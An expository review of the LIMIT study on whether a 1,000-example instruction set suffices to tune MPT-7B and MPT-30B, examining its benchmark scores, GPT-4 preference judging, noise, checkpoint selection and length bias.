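# LIMIT: testing whether a small instruction set is enough, on benchmarks and with a model as judge

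## The claim under test, the data and the training

A large language model starts as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next piece of text in an enormous quantity of documents. A base model holds a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant, since it may answer a question by writing three more questions. Developers therefore train it further on pairs of an instruction and a good response, which is called instruction tuning. In 2023 researchers disagreed widely about how many pairs this takes. Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) ran a fairly small test of the question in *LIMIT*, presented at a workshop on instruction tuning at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They tuned copies of each of two open base models on sets of between 1,000 and about 60,000 examples and scored the results in two ways.

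### Fifteen million examples or one thousand

Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) at Google made the case for more data in *The Flan Collection*. They gathered about 15 million examples covering 1,836 tasks, largely by rewriting existing academic datasets as instructions. They then tuned T5, an older Google model, on this collection and tested it on benchmarks they had kept out of the training. At 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), their model scored 50.3% on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. The same base model scored 46.1% with the best of the earlier collections they tried and 35.6% with the worst. MMLU scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks, and for every model but the smallest they were still rising at 1,836 tasks. But Longpre and colleagues varied the number of tasks here, not the number of examples per task, so their evidence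 for more data is partly evidence for more varied data. They also warned against expecting much from yet more tasks without attention to diversity and quality.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a team mostly at Meta, tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples. They expected this to work because they hypothesized that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, the text-prediction stage, while alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, and reasoned that if the later training mostly teaches style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

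The corollary is easier to test experimentally than the hypothesis, and its failure would cast doubt on the hypothesis. Its success would not prove the hypothesis, because a small set might work for some other reason. The difficulty is the word "suffice", since a test has to specify what the set should be enough for and by which measure.

To measure preference, Zhou and colleagues assembled 300 test prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 of their own, and generated one answer to each from their model and from five others. Crowd workers compared two answers at a time and marked one as better, or neither as significantly better. The team then gave GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, the same instructions and pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the crowd workers 78% of the time, while the crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time. The crowd workers rated the 1,000-example model's answer at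 least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as the answer from DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. The model also beat a version of the same LLaMA model that the team had tuned on the Alpaca dataset's 52,000 examples. In a side experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the team enlarged a training set from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange up to sixteenfold and saw no gain in the helpfulness grades that ChatGPT gave the answers.

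None of this involved a benchmark. In *MetaAI*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, the writer reported checking every reference in the bibliography before believing this. The writer argued that users care whether a chatbot gets facts right, passes a medical exam or writes working code, and that preference over 300 prompts is a bad stand-in for any of these. The writer also disliked that the headline figures combined wins with ties. The 43% against GPT-4 consisted of 18% wins and 25% ties, and the writer estimated 29% with the ties removed.

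One commenter objected, doubting that alignment training would change scores on a capability benchmark such as MMLU at all. Another thought human evaluation was better than most benchmarks, because test questions leak into training data and many benchmarks are badly built. The second objection is a strong one. The first is hard to reconcile with the Flan results, where the choice of tuning data alone changed one base model's MMLU score by almost 15 points, though that tuning used academic tasks, not the chat-style answers the commenter probably had in mind. Whether or not these objections hold, nobody could tell from *LIMA* whether 1,000 examples had taught the model anything besides a pleasing style.

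The vagueness of the hypothesis took longer to address. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) note that some later critics judged the hypothesis incomplete. These critics took it to mean that performance should level off after a few examples, and they showed that on many tasks it keeps improving. The paper makes the hypothesis more precise by including a target score. Let C(T, δ) be the length of the shortest computer program that reaches score δ on task T, and C(T, δ | θ) the length of the shortest such program with access to the weights θ of a pretrained model. The restated hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, C(T, δ) is large and C(T, δ | θ) is small. On grade-school mathematics problems, base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided, while a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought a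 32-billion-parameter base model to 72.2%.

That is good evidence that a little information can have a large effect, but it does not establish how little is enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to name a threshold. On their account, a small training set can be ample for one target score and useless for a higher one. They measure the size of a training set by its compressed length rather than its number of examples, a distinction that bears directly on the 2023 comparisons.

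Jha and colleagues worked before this restatement and made a more practical complaint, that the two camps had evaluated their models in different ways. A benchmark has fixed correct answers, so scoring takes no judgement, but it gives little idea of whether a page of advice is clear or well organised. For open-ended questions, researchers instead compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. By 2023 they often used another language model to do this, because people are slow and expensive. Longpre and colleagues had relied on benchmarks and Zhou and colleagues on preferences, so both could be right by their own measure. *LIMIT* tests whether a small set of examples can do well on both at once, using the Eval Gauntlet, a suite of benchmarks, and GPT-4 as the judge of paired answers. The test does not cover teaching a model new facts. Jha and colleagues accept that more data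 is better for that, and they suspect that Flan's 15 million examples taught some new facts as well.

### Three training sets

Both base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, came from MosaicML, which released them under a licence that allows commercial use. They have 7 and 30 billion parameters, and MosaicML pretrained each on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The study tuned them on three public datasets.

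Meta's LIMA set has 1,000 examples: 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, 50 from an academic collection of language tasks, and 200 written by the team. The team dropped Stack Exchange answers that were under 1,200 characters, over 4,096 characters, or written in the first person. In one example, the question is whether it is worth patenting an algorithm without the money to defend the patent. The response has two full paragraphs covering deterrence, licensing, litigation funding and selling the patent.

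Instruct-v1, which MosaicML had used to make its own instruction-following version of MPT-7B, has 59,300 examples. About 15,000 come from Dolly-15k, a Databricks dataset of questions, summaries, classifications and similar tasks. The rest are opening exchanges from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's record of conversations between crowd workers and its models. Many of these exchanges are short. Jha and colleagues print samples from the two Instruct sets together, and one that appears to come from HH-RLHF asks how to cook food while camping. The two-sentence response says to build a fire and heat the food in a pot on top of it.

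MosaicML trained the instruction-following version of MPT-30B on Instruct-v3, a set of 56,200 examples. To build it, MosaicML filtered Instruct-v1 and added mathematics, database queries and many questions about long passages. One mathematics example asks for the volume of a cone given its height and slant height; the response finds the radius using Pythagoras' theorem and gets 100π. One reading example includes the entire plot of a samurai film, over a thousand words long, followed by five questions, and the response to one of them is just "Hidetora".

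| Source in Instruct-v3 | Examples | Tokens (millions) | Tokens per example (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly and HH-RLHF, filtered | 34,333 | 5.89 | 172 |
| Competition Math | 4,995 | 1.6 | 320 |
| GSM8K word problems with reasoning | 4,995 | 3.36 | 673 |
| DuoRC (questions on passages) | 4,986 | 7.8 | 1,564 |
| Qasper (questions on research papers) | 1,998 | 8.72 | 4,364 |
| SQuALITY, as questions and answers | 1,963 | 11.29 | 5,751 |
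| SummScreen (screenplays) | 1,498 | 4.97 | 3,318 |
| Spider (text to database query) | 999 | 0.089 | 89 |
| DialogSum (dialogues) | 400 | 0.1 | 250 |

Calculating from these figures, DuoRC, Qasper, SQuALITY and SummScreen make up about 19% of the examples in Instruct-v3 and 75% of the tokens. Measured by tokens, the dataset is therefore mostly reading comprehension.

Jha and colleagues say that benchmark performance was an implicit goal of both Instruct sets. The LIMA set therefore differs from a full Instruct set in subject matter, length and tone as well as number of examples, and any of these could explain a difference in scores. To separate size from content, the study also used random samples of the Instruct sets, with 5,000 examples from Instruct-v1 for MPT-7B and 1,000 from Instruct-v3 for MPT-30B. Comparing a sample with its full set tests the effect of size while keeping the kind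 of material the same, and comparing it with the LIMA set tests the effect of the kind of material. At 30B, the sample and the LIMA set have the same number of examples.

The number of examples is a poor measure of size, though. Zhou and colleagues give the count and average response length for each of their sources, which work out to about 685,000 response tokens in total, or 685 per example. wikiHow alone supplies more than half. The Dolly and HH-RLHF part of Instruct-v3, which came from Instruct-v1's material, averages 172 tokens per example including the prompt. If that average holds for Instruct-v1, the 5,000-example subset contains about 860,000 tokens and the LIMA set roughly 760,000, counting prompts in both. The subset would then have five times as many examples as the LIMA set but only about 1.1 times as much text, and the LIMA set may well have more response text. For the full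 Instruct-v1, the ratio falls from 59 to one in examples to about 13 to one in text. These figures are rough, since MosaicML's filtering may have changed the average and the two teams may have counted tokens differently, but such errors are unlikely to account for the large difference between the example and text ratios.

At 30B, the two training sets have the same number of examples, but the difference in response text goes the other way. In a typical random sample of 1,000 examples from Instruct-v3, those from outside the four passage-heavy sources total about 197,000 tokens, again including prompts. Answers to questions about the passages add little if most are as short as "Hidetora". On that assumption, the LIMA set has about three times as much response text as the subset, perhaps more.

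### The training runs

Every example went into the same template, which the study borrowed from Alpaca: a short preamble announcing an instruction and asking for a fitting response, then the instruction under one heading and the response under another. The model's task was to predict the response one token at a time. For an instruction x and a response with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

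L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the response tokens only. The prompt still shapes each prediction, but the model gets no training in reproducing it. For the samurai film this means that a thousand words of plot serve as context for a few dozen tokens of actual practice. It also gives some protection against mistakes. One of the printed word-problem items has several solved problems in its prompt, and in one of those the solution divides $41,040 by ten, gets $41,040, and then gives the answer as 4,104. The loss never rewards the model for copying that.

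Jha and colleagues trained on eight A100 graphics processors, with 48 examples per batch for MPT-7B and 72 for MPT-30B. The learning rate, which sets how much the model's parameters change after each batch, rose over the first 50 batches (warm-up) and then fell linearly over a schedule of ten epochs, or passes through the data. They used the AdamW optimizer for MPT-7B, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and LionW, which needs less memory, for MPT-30B, with a peak of 1 × 10⁻⁶. Neither run used weight decay. From each run they kept the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, with the best benchmark results, which was never the last one.

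The chosen epochs determine how much training each finished model received. In the table, "mixture" means the Instruct subset and the LIMA set together.

| Base model and training set | Epoch kept | Samples processed | Updates (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B, LIMA set | 4 | 4,000 | 83 |
| MPT-7B, Instruct subset | 4 | 20,000 | 417 |
| MPT-7B, mixture | 4 | 24,000 | 500 |
| MPT-7B, full Instruct-v1 | 2 | 118,600 | 2,470 |
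| MPT-30B, LIMA set | 6 | 6,000 | 83 |
| MPT-30B, Instruct subset | 6 | 6,000 | 83 |
| MPT-30B, mixture | 6 | 12,000 | 167 |
| MPT-30B, full Instruct-v3 | 2 | 112,400 | 1,560 |

The 7B LIMA model trained for only 83 updates, and the first 50 were warm-up. It had about 33 updates after the learning rate reached its peak, while its counterpart trained on the full Instruct-v1 had more than 2,400. The two models therefore differ almost as much in their amount of training as in their training data.

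The training settings also differ from those used for the original LIMA model. Zhou and colleagues used batches of 32 and no warm-up, started at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, twice the MPT-7B peak, and picked their checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth epochs, or roughly 156 to 313 updates. They note in a footnote that a 7B model can learn from 1,000 examples but that training was more stable with at least 2,000. MPT-7B therefore got lighter training on the LIMA set than the original model did. If it scores poorly, the cause could be the lighter training or the small number of examples, as well as their content.

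The 30B runs are easier to interpret because the LIMA set and the Instruct subset each supplied 1,000 examples, and both models stopped after six epochs and 83 updates. The main differences between the runs were the kind of example and the length of its response.

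## Scoring the models on standard benchmarks

Jha and colleagues measured benchmark performance with the Eval Gauntlet, MosaicML's suite of 34 public tests for comparing language models. They used five of its categories: world knowledge, commonsense reasoning, language understanding, symbolic problem solving (mostly arithmetic and logic) and reading comprehension. They left out a sixth, programming.

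### From answers to a score

In the multiple-choice tests the model never writes an answer. As MosaicML describes the procedure, the software runs the question through the model once with each option, and takes the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text. For an option with tokens a₁ to aₙ following a question q, it is

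perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁))

Dividing by n makes this a per-token figure, so an option does not lose just because it has more tokens. Suppose a model gives a one-token option a probability of 0.2 and the two tokens of another option probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. The perplexities are 5 and 4, so the two-token option wins, even though its total probability is only 0.0625. For MMLU and most of the other tests with individually printed scores, the prompt begins with ten solved questions, so even a base model has examples of what an answer should look like.

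Other tests need written output, which is scored strictly. In question answering, the output has to begin with the correct answer or a listed alternative. In LAMBADA, where the model completes a passage from a book, its most probable tokens have to match the correct ones exactly. A model that writes a friendly sentence before the correct answer scores nothing, which could lower the scores of models trained on the long responses in the LIMA set.

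Guessing on four-option questions gets about 25% of them right, so the Gauntlet rescales each accuracy:

score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

After correcting for chance, an accuracy of 30% against a chance level of 25% becomes (0.30 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.067. A perfect model still scores 1, and a guessing model scores 0. The correction also enlarges differences, so one percentage point of accuracy becomes 0.013 on a four-option test and 0.02 on a yes/no test.

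The Gauntlet then averages the scores within each category and averages the five category scores to get the overall score. If tests count equally within a category, as this description implies, Novel Concepts, with 32 questions, has the same weight as MMLU, with 14,042. Reading comprehension has four tests and symbolic problem solving has ten, so each reading test counts two and a half times as much towards the overall score as each symbolic one.

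### The average scores

| Training set | MPT-7B | MPT-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.333 | 0.429 |
| LIMA set | 0.341 | 0.439 |
| Instruct subset | 0.356 | 0.466 |
| Full Instruct set | 0.360 | 0.461 |

All the tuned models beat their base models, but by 0.037 at most, while the 30B base model scored 0.096 above the 7B one. At each model size, the LIMA set produced about 30% of the full Instruct set's gain. The Instruct subset produced 85% of the full set's gain at 7B and slightly exceeded it at 30B.

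The cleanest comparison is between the two 30B models that were each trained on 1,000 examples for 83 updates. The model trained on the Instruct subset scored 0.027 higher than the one trained on the LIMA set, and the number of examples or updates cannot explain the difference.

Jha and colleagues conclude that the variety of tasks in the Instruct sets drives the Gauntlet scores and that the number of examples hardly matters. They think a small dataset is enough if it covers the kind of task the model will face. They add that they picked their subsets at random, so the result did not depend on careful selection. For the 7B model, they tried random samples of 1,000 to 10,000 examples but report scores only for 5,000, so it is unclear whether 1,000 would have been enough.

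Each base model had its own Instruct set, so Jha and colleagues also swapped the two sets to check whether the findings depended on that pairing. MPT-7B and MPT-30B each reached a similar average score with either set. After the swap, 5,000 examples still did about as well as the full set for MPT-7B, and 1,000 did about as well for MPT-30B.

This is good evidence that the parity between subset and full set holds for more than one dataset. It is slightly at odds with the other half of the conclusion, though, because the choice between the two Instruct sets barely changed the average even though they differ greatly in composition.

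### Which tests account for the differences

The category scores for MPT-30B, from the paper's appendix, narrow down what "the kind of data" means here.

| MPT-30B | Base | LIMA set | Instruct subset | Full Instruct-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 0.491 | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.487 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 0.464 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.474 |
| Language understanding | 0.474 | 0.483 | 0.517 | 0.505 |
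| Symbolic problem solving | 0.231 | 0.246 | 0.241 | 0.236 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.484 | 0.456 | 0.582 | 0.602 |
| Mean without reading (calculated) | 0.415 | 0.435 | 0.438 | 0.426 |

The full Instruct model leads the LIMA model overall only because of reading comprehension, where it scored 0.602 against 0.456. The LIMA model is slightly ahead on the mean of the other four categories. At 30B, it fell behind on only two categories, reading comprehension and, by a much smaller margin, language understanding, although Jha and colleagues write that it fell behind on several. Reading comprehension also accounts for 0.025 of the subset's 0.027 lead in the comparison between the two 1,000-example models.

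Jha and colleagues attribute the reading gap, probably correctly, to the many reading-comprehension examples in Instruct-v3. A random 1,000 examples from Instruct-v3 would include about 190 from its four passage-heavy sources, so the model seems to have needed very few such examples. It is less clear what the model learned from them. One of the four reading tests, SQuAD, requires the exact answer, so a LIMA model could lose points there by being wordy. But wordiness can hardly explain the whole gap, because the LIMA model also trailed on BoolQ, a test with yes/no questions about short passages. If chance on BoolQ is 50%, BoolQ accounts for about 0.043 of the 0.146 gap in the category. The rest must come from SQuAD, a set of questions on medical papers and a set of fables, and the paper has no separate scores for these.

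At 7B, reading accounts for a smaller share of the full Instruct model's lead over the LIMA model, about two thirds. The full Instruct model also leads on the mean of the other four categories, 0.342 to 0.334. The 7B results therefore give some support to a broader benefit from Instruct-style data, while the 30B results mainly support a benefit for reading.

The claim that quantity hardly matters also looks weaker on individual tests. These are MPT-30B's accuracies on four of them, without correction for guessing. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a scenario.

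| MPT-30B | Base | LIMA set | Instruct subset | Full Instruct-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.483 | 0.468 | 0.481 | 0.502 |
| HellaSwag | 0.815 | 0.822 | 0.818 | 0.840 |
| LAMBADA | 0.769 | 0.754 | 0.776 | 0.726 |
| BoolQ | 0.757 | 0.753 | 0.852 | 0.839 |

On MMLU, the model trained on 1,000 Instruct examples stayed at the base model's level, while the one trained on all 56,200 gained about two points. The gap between them is roughly 3.5 times the standard error due to the finite number of questions. HellaSwag shows the same pattern. On LAMBADA, the subset model again stayed close to the base model, but the full Instruct model dropped by more than four points. The full set therefore changed the model more than the subset did, but its gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. The two models' averages, 0.466 and 0.461, are close despite these differences on individual tests.

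The MMLU gap at 30B doesn't prove that more examples raise scores, because the full Instruct model also trained for about 19 times as many updates and there is only one model of each kind. At 7B, the subset and full-set models score almost the same (0.317 and 0.316), compared with 0.280 for the base model. The 7B subset was five times as large as the 30B one, and its model trained for 417 updates, so the subset may have been large enough to match the full set.

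### How much of this could be noise

Two training runs on identical data can produce different models if the examples arrive in a different order. Researchers usually measure this variation by repeating the run with different random seeds, the numbers that determine such arbitrary choices. Jha and colleagues trained each model once, citing the high compute requirements, and say they found the variance hard to quantify. They suggest that the swapped datasets partly make up for the lack of repeated runs, but a swap changes the data as well as the run, so it cannot isolate the variation between runs.

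In other settings, the spread between seeds has ranged from trivial to very large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They estimated training variance at about twice the sampling error of their 1,000-question test. Much of the drop in the lowest-scoring run came from logic questions. The model in that run also failed to put its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. For both reasons, a swing this large may not carry over to the Gauntlet.

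*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance over five seeds of 12.83 on COPA and only 0.07 on another task. COPA is a 100-question test that is also part of the Gauntlet, and its variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.6 points, enough to move the Gauntlet's commonsense category by about 0.012. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) report more reassuring results in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They tuned two models on the same instruction data with three seeds each, and factual knowledge varied slightly less than the cognitive biases they were studying, which varied only a little.

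LIMIT's appendix includes something close to a repeat run. It lists Gauntlet scores for the Instruct models that MosaicML had publicly released, which were trained on the same Instruct sets as the study's own versions. The released models averaged 0.355 at 7B and 0.465 at 30B, compared with 0.360 and 0.461 for the study's versions. The overall averages look repeatable to within about 0.005, though two pairs are too few for a reliable estimate and training settings may have differed.

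Scores on single categories look less stable. The released 30B model scored 0.513 on commonsense reasoning, while the study's version scored 0.474. Using the released model shrinks the LIMA model's lead on the four non-reading categories from 0.009 to 0.003, so it is safer to call that result a tie. It would not erase the 0.146 gap in reading comprehension, because the released model scored 0.599 there.

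Kirouane and Petrocheilos also give a formula for the number of runs needed per training set to detect a difference Δ, given a standard deviation of σ between runs. At the usual 5% significance level, with a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, the formula is n ≈ 21(σ/Δ)². If σ on the Gauntlet average were 0.01, five runs of each would be enough to confirm the 0.022 gap between the LIMA and full Instruct models at 30B, while the 0.005 gap between the subset and the full set would take 84 runs of each. A single run of each can make a large difference between the subset and the full set unlikely, but it cannot establish that they are equal.

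The study's selection method biases the tuned models' scores upward, in addition to the noise. Jha and colleagues used the same Gauntlet to pick a checkpoint from each ten-epoch run and to report its score, and they picked the learning rate by performance on a few Gauntlet tasks. The best of ten independent noisy measurements is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the real advantage is smaller, but the base model had only one checkpoint and therefore no advantage. With a standard deviation of about 0.005 between checkpoints, selection alone could produce a gain as large as the 7B LIMA model's 0.008 over its base. Comparisons between tuned models are less biased because every tuned model was selected the same way.

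It would be fairer to choose the checkpoint on one group of tests and report scores on another. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of 30 benchmarks and 375 models, found that averaging results over several checkpoints consistently reduced noise, and recommends doing so.

The baseline is also uncertain, because the appendix gives the base MPT-7B an average of 0.333 in one table and 0.324 in another. This difference of 0.009 is larger than the LIMA model's whole gain. Both figures describe the same published model, so random seeds cannot be the cause. Nearly all of the difference comes from reading comprehension, where the average is 0.380 in the first table and 0.336 in the second. The other categories agree to within 0.002. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but it looks like a change in how one of the reading tests was prompted or scored.

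Such discrepancies are fairly common. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes an investigation that began when LLaMA's MMLU score on a public leaderboard was much lower than the one in the model's own paper. Scores in a single table are still comparable if they all came from the same setup, but the gain at 7B is 0.008 or 0.017, depending on the baseline.

Some of the tests also measure models of this size poorly. After LIMIT, Databricks trained five 3-billion-parameter models on increasing amounts of data and checked whether each Gauntlet test ranked them in the right order. The team removed tests that failed this check but kept MMLU, although these small models did no better on it than guessing. Scores on Strategy QA, one of the commonsense tests in LIMIT, rose with more training when the prompt had no solved examples and fell with more training when it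 had one. Barton (2024), in *Calibrating the Mosaic Evaluation Gauntlet*, a talk on the same work, adds that scores on a BIG-bench mathematics test fell as training increased.

The base MPT-7B scored 28.0% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In *Does your data spark joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) got 35.7% from a 7B model also trained on a trillion tokens. They warned that at smaller scales, differences between pretraining mixes on such benchmarks are often noise. The 30B model scores well above guessing, so its MMLU results deserve more weight than the 7B results.

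The compute required is a reasonable excuse for not repeating the largest runs, but the smaller ones needed much less. Ten epochs on the full Instruct-v3 come to 562,000 samples, while ten epochs on the LIMA set or the 30B Instruct subset come to only 10,000, with examples of about the same average length. Four more runs on each of the small sets would have added 80,000 samples, about a seventh of the single large run, plus the compute for scoring the extra checkpoints. Researchers have used far more compute to estimate how much scores vary between runs. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes ten 7B models trained from scratch on 210 billion tokens each, identical except for the seed.

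## Scoring the models with GPT-4 as judge

Jha and colleagues had their models answer open-ended prompts and asked GPT-4 to compare the answers. The LIMA models ranked above the Instruct models at both sizes, the reverse of the benchmark ranking.

### How the judging worked

Each MPT model answered the 300 prompts that Zhou and colleagues had assembled to test the original LIMA model. It answered every prompt three times at a temperature of 0.9, which makes the choice of words random enough for the answers to differ. A prompt and its answer together could not exceed 2,048 tokens.

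Jha and colleagues compared two models by passing pairs of their answers to the AlpacaEval software. They used only its judging procedure, not the standard AlpacaEval benchmark, which has its own 805 instructions and compares every model with one fixed baseline.

The judge was GPT-4-0613, a fixed version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Its prompt describes the task as making a leaderboard, includes the instruction and the two answers, and asks for "the ranking that the majority of humans would give", without defining quality. GPT-4 has to reply with only the ranking, so it writes no reasoning before deciding.

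AlpacaEval randomises the order of the two answers because some judges favour a particular position. With the order randomised, a judge that picks by position will choose each model about equally often, which pulls the preference rate towards 50%. Position bias could therefore hide a difference between two models, but it could not have created the LIMA models' lead.

The paper describes the pipeline as discarding ties, which removed one to five prompts per comparison, but also lists the lack of a tie option as a limitation. Presumably the prompt never offered a tie, but GPT-4 occasionally gave both answers the same rank. In practice, GPT-4 had to pick a winner even when the answers were equally good.

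### The preference rates

Each rate below is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the Instruct model to the LIMA model of the same size, averaged over the three sets of answers.

| Model compared with the LIMA model | Preference rate | 95% margin in points (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B, Instruct subset (5,000 examples) | 40.9% | ±5.6 |
| MPT-7B, full Instruct-v1 (59,300) | 45.3% | ±5.6 |
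| MPT-30B, Instruct subset (1,000) | 20.5% | ±4.6 |
| MPT-30B, full Instruct-v3 (56,200) | 39.3% | ±5.5 |

The margins treat the 300 prompts as the independent units, so that for a preference rate p

margin = 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / 300)

Having three answers per prompt can only narrow the margins of error. If GPT-4's three verdicts on a prompt always agreed, the second and third would add no information and the margins would stay the same. If the verdicts were unrelated, there would be 900 independent units and the margins for the 7B models would shrink to about ±3.2. The actual margins lie between these two cases. The LIMA model's lead is clear in three of the four comparisons on either assumption, but its lead over the full Instruct model at 7B is only 4.7 points from an even split and may be due to chance.

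These margins do not include variation between training runs. Jha and colleagues swapped the two Instruct sets between the base models and found that GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA models, which suggests that the preference did not come from one unlucky Instruct run. But they apparently used the same LIMA model at each size throughout, so one lucky LIMA run would have shifted every comparison at that size. They chose checkpoints by benchmark score, which biases the benchmark results upward but not the preference rates.

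The 20.5% is the most informative figure because it again compares the two models trained on the same number of examples for the same number of updates. The Instruct subset model had scored higher on the Gauntlet, but GPT-4 preferred the LIMA model's answers almost four times out of five.

Jha and colleagues draw the same conclusion about size from the judging as from the benchmarks, but they don't discuss the difference between the two 30B Instruct models. Against the LIMA model, the one trained on the full set scored 39.3%, almost twice the 20.5% scored by the one trained on 1,000 examples of the same material. The gap is 18.8 points, with a margin of error of about 7 if the two comparisons are independent. Within the Instruct family, more training data therefore appeared to improve the judged results, even though the two models' benchmark averages were nearly equal. At 7B, where the subset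 had 5,000 examples, the gap is 4.4 points, which is well within the noise.

The comparison is indirect because the paper does not report GPT-4 judging the two Instruct models against each other. The Bradley–Terry model can be used to estimate the result. It gives each competitor a single strength and sets the odds of winning equal to the ratio of strengths. The odds against the LIMA model are 0.393/0.607 = 0.65 for the full Instruct model and 0.205/0.795 = 0.26 for the subset model. The ratio of these odds is 2.5, so the full Instruct model should beat the subset model about 72% of the time. But preferences between texts may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, and a direct comparison could give a different result. As with the MMLU gap, the full Instruct model's advantage may also come from its longer training.

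### Test prompts that resemble the training data

Zhou and colleagues made both the LIMA training set and the 300 test prompts, and both consist largely of open-ended questions. Training on the LIMA set therefore prepares a model for this test, much as the Instruct models' training had prepared them for the reading tests in the Gauntlet.

Jha and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They repeated the judging with 300 prompts from the Instruct-v3 test set, which should have favored the Instruct models, and GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA models at both sizes. This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that a model wins whenever the prompts resemble its own training data.

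The result is also a little suspicious, because the 30B LIMA model was much worse than the full Instruct model at reading comprehension on the benchmarks. If the test set has the same mix as the training set, about a fifth of its prompts ask questions about long passages, and many of those have a short correct answer. The LIMA model may have won on the other four fifths, most of which are ordinary requests from Dolly and HH-RLHF. The 2,048-token limit, if it applied here too, would also have excluded or cut off many of the long passages. But GPT-4 may have preferred a full paragraph to a correct one-word answer, and without a breakdown by type of prompt there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

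### Length and bullet points

Jha and colleagues noticed when reading sample answers that the LIMA models tended to write more and use bullet points. They acknowledge earlier findings that GPT-4 favours long, confident answers with bullet points, and say they did not compare the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4 could therefore have been rewarding the length and formatting of the LIMA answers.

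The paper's printed examples give mixed evidence on whether the LIMA models answer better. One prompt asks how a non-academic can tell whether scholars accept a book. The 7B LIMA model wrote three bullet points, about 170 words in total, and ended each by calling the book "a reliable source of information in the field". The full Instruct model named citations, university syllabi and journal reviews in about 70 words, and many readers would prefer its answer. Another prompt asks the model to speak as a climber reaching the summit of Everest. Here the 30B LIMA model's answer is better than the subset model's for reasons unrelated to length. Both wrote a little over 90 words, but only the LIMA model stayed in character. The subset model began warning the reader about the cold and finished by congratulating them.

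Length can produce differences as large as those in the table. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with itself, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Its win rate against its own standard answers fell from 50% to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise, and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. The drop from asking for brevity was nearly as large as the margin by which the 30B subset model lost to the LIMA model.

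They then corrected for length with a regression. With a fixed baseline, the probability that the judge prefers a model's answer to instruction x is

P = logistic(θ + φ tanh(Δ/s) + ψγₓ)

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh makes each further increase in length matter less. The last term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. Setting Δ to zero in the fitted model and averaging over the instructions estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models this improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

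Running the same regression on the MPT verdicts would require only the saved answers, with no new training. If the LIMA answers were nearly always longer, though, the estimate for answers of equal length would rest on very few cases. The regression would also count useful extra detail as bias.

Training on long responses may make a model better as well as wordier. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from Alpaca's 52,000. GPT-3.5 had graded most of these examples as middling in quality, but GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one tuned on the LIMA set by 46.3% to 28.3%, with the rest ties, and to one tuned on all of Alpaca by 72.4% to 15.2%. Using Google's PaLM-2 as judge gave similar results. With the larger Llama-2-13B, the model tuned on the LIMA set won by 44.3% to 36.2%, so the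 advantage over LIMA depends on the base model.

Zhao and colleagues made several checks that *LIMIT* lacks:

- The 7B models tuned on the longest Alpaca examples and on the LIMA set wrote answers of similar length, 225 and 212 tokens on average, so length cannot explain the preference between those two.
- With Mistral-7B, they prompted the full-Alpaca model to write several paragraphs, which brought its answers to 197 tokens against 184 for the long-example model. GPT-4 still preferred the long-example model, 56.3% to 23.2%.
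- In 425 comparisons by people, whom they told to disregard length, the long-example model won 71.0% against the full-Alpaca model.

*LIMIT* calls this conclusive evidence that length bias in the judges does not explain its results. That is somewhat too strong, since people may not be able to ignore length when asked, and the human test covered only one pair of models. But it is good evidence that long training examples can produce better answers, even at equal length. The LIMA models' lead may therefore be real, but its source is less clear. The LIMA set contains roughly three times as much response text as the 30B Instruct subset, and *LIMIT* cannot separate the effect of the extra text from that of careful selection.

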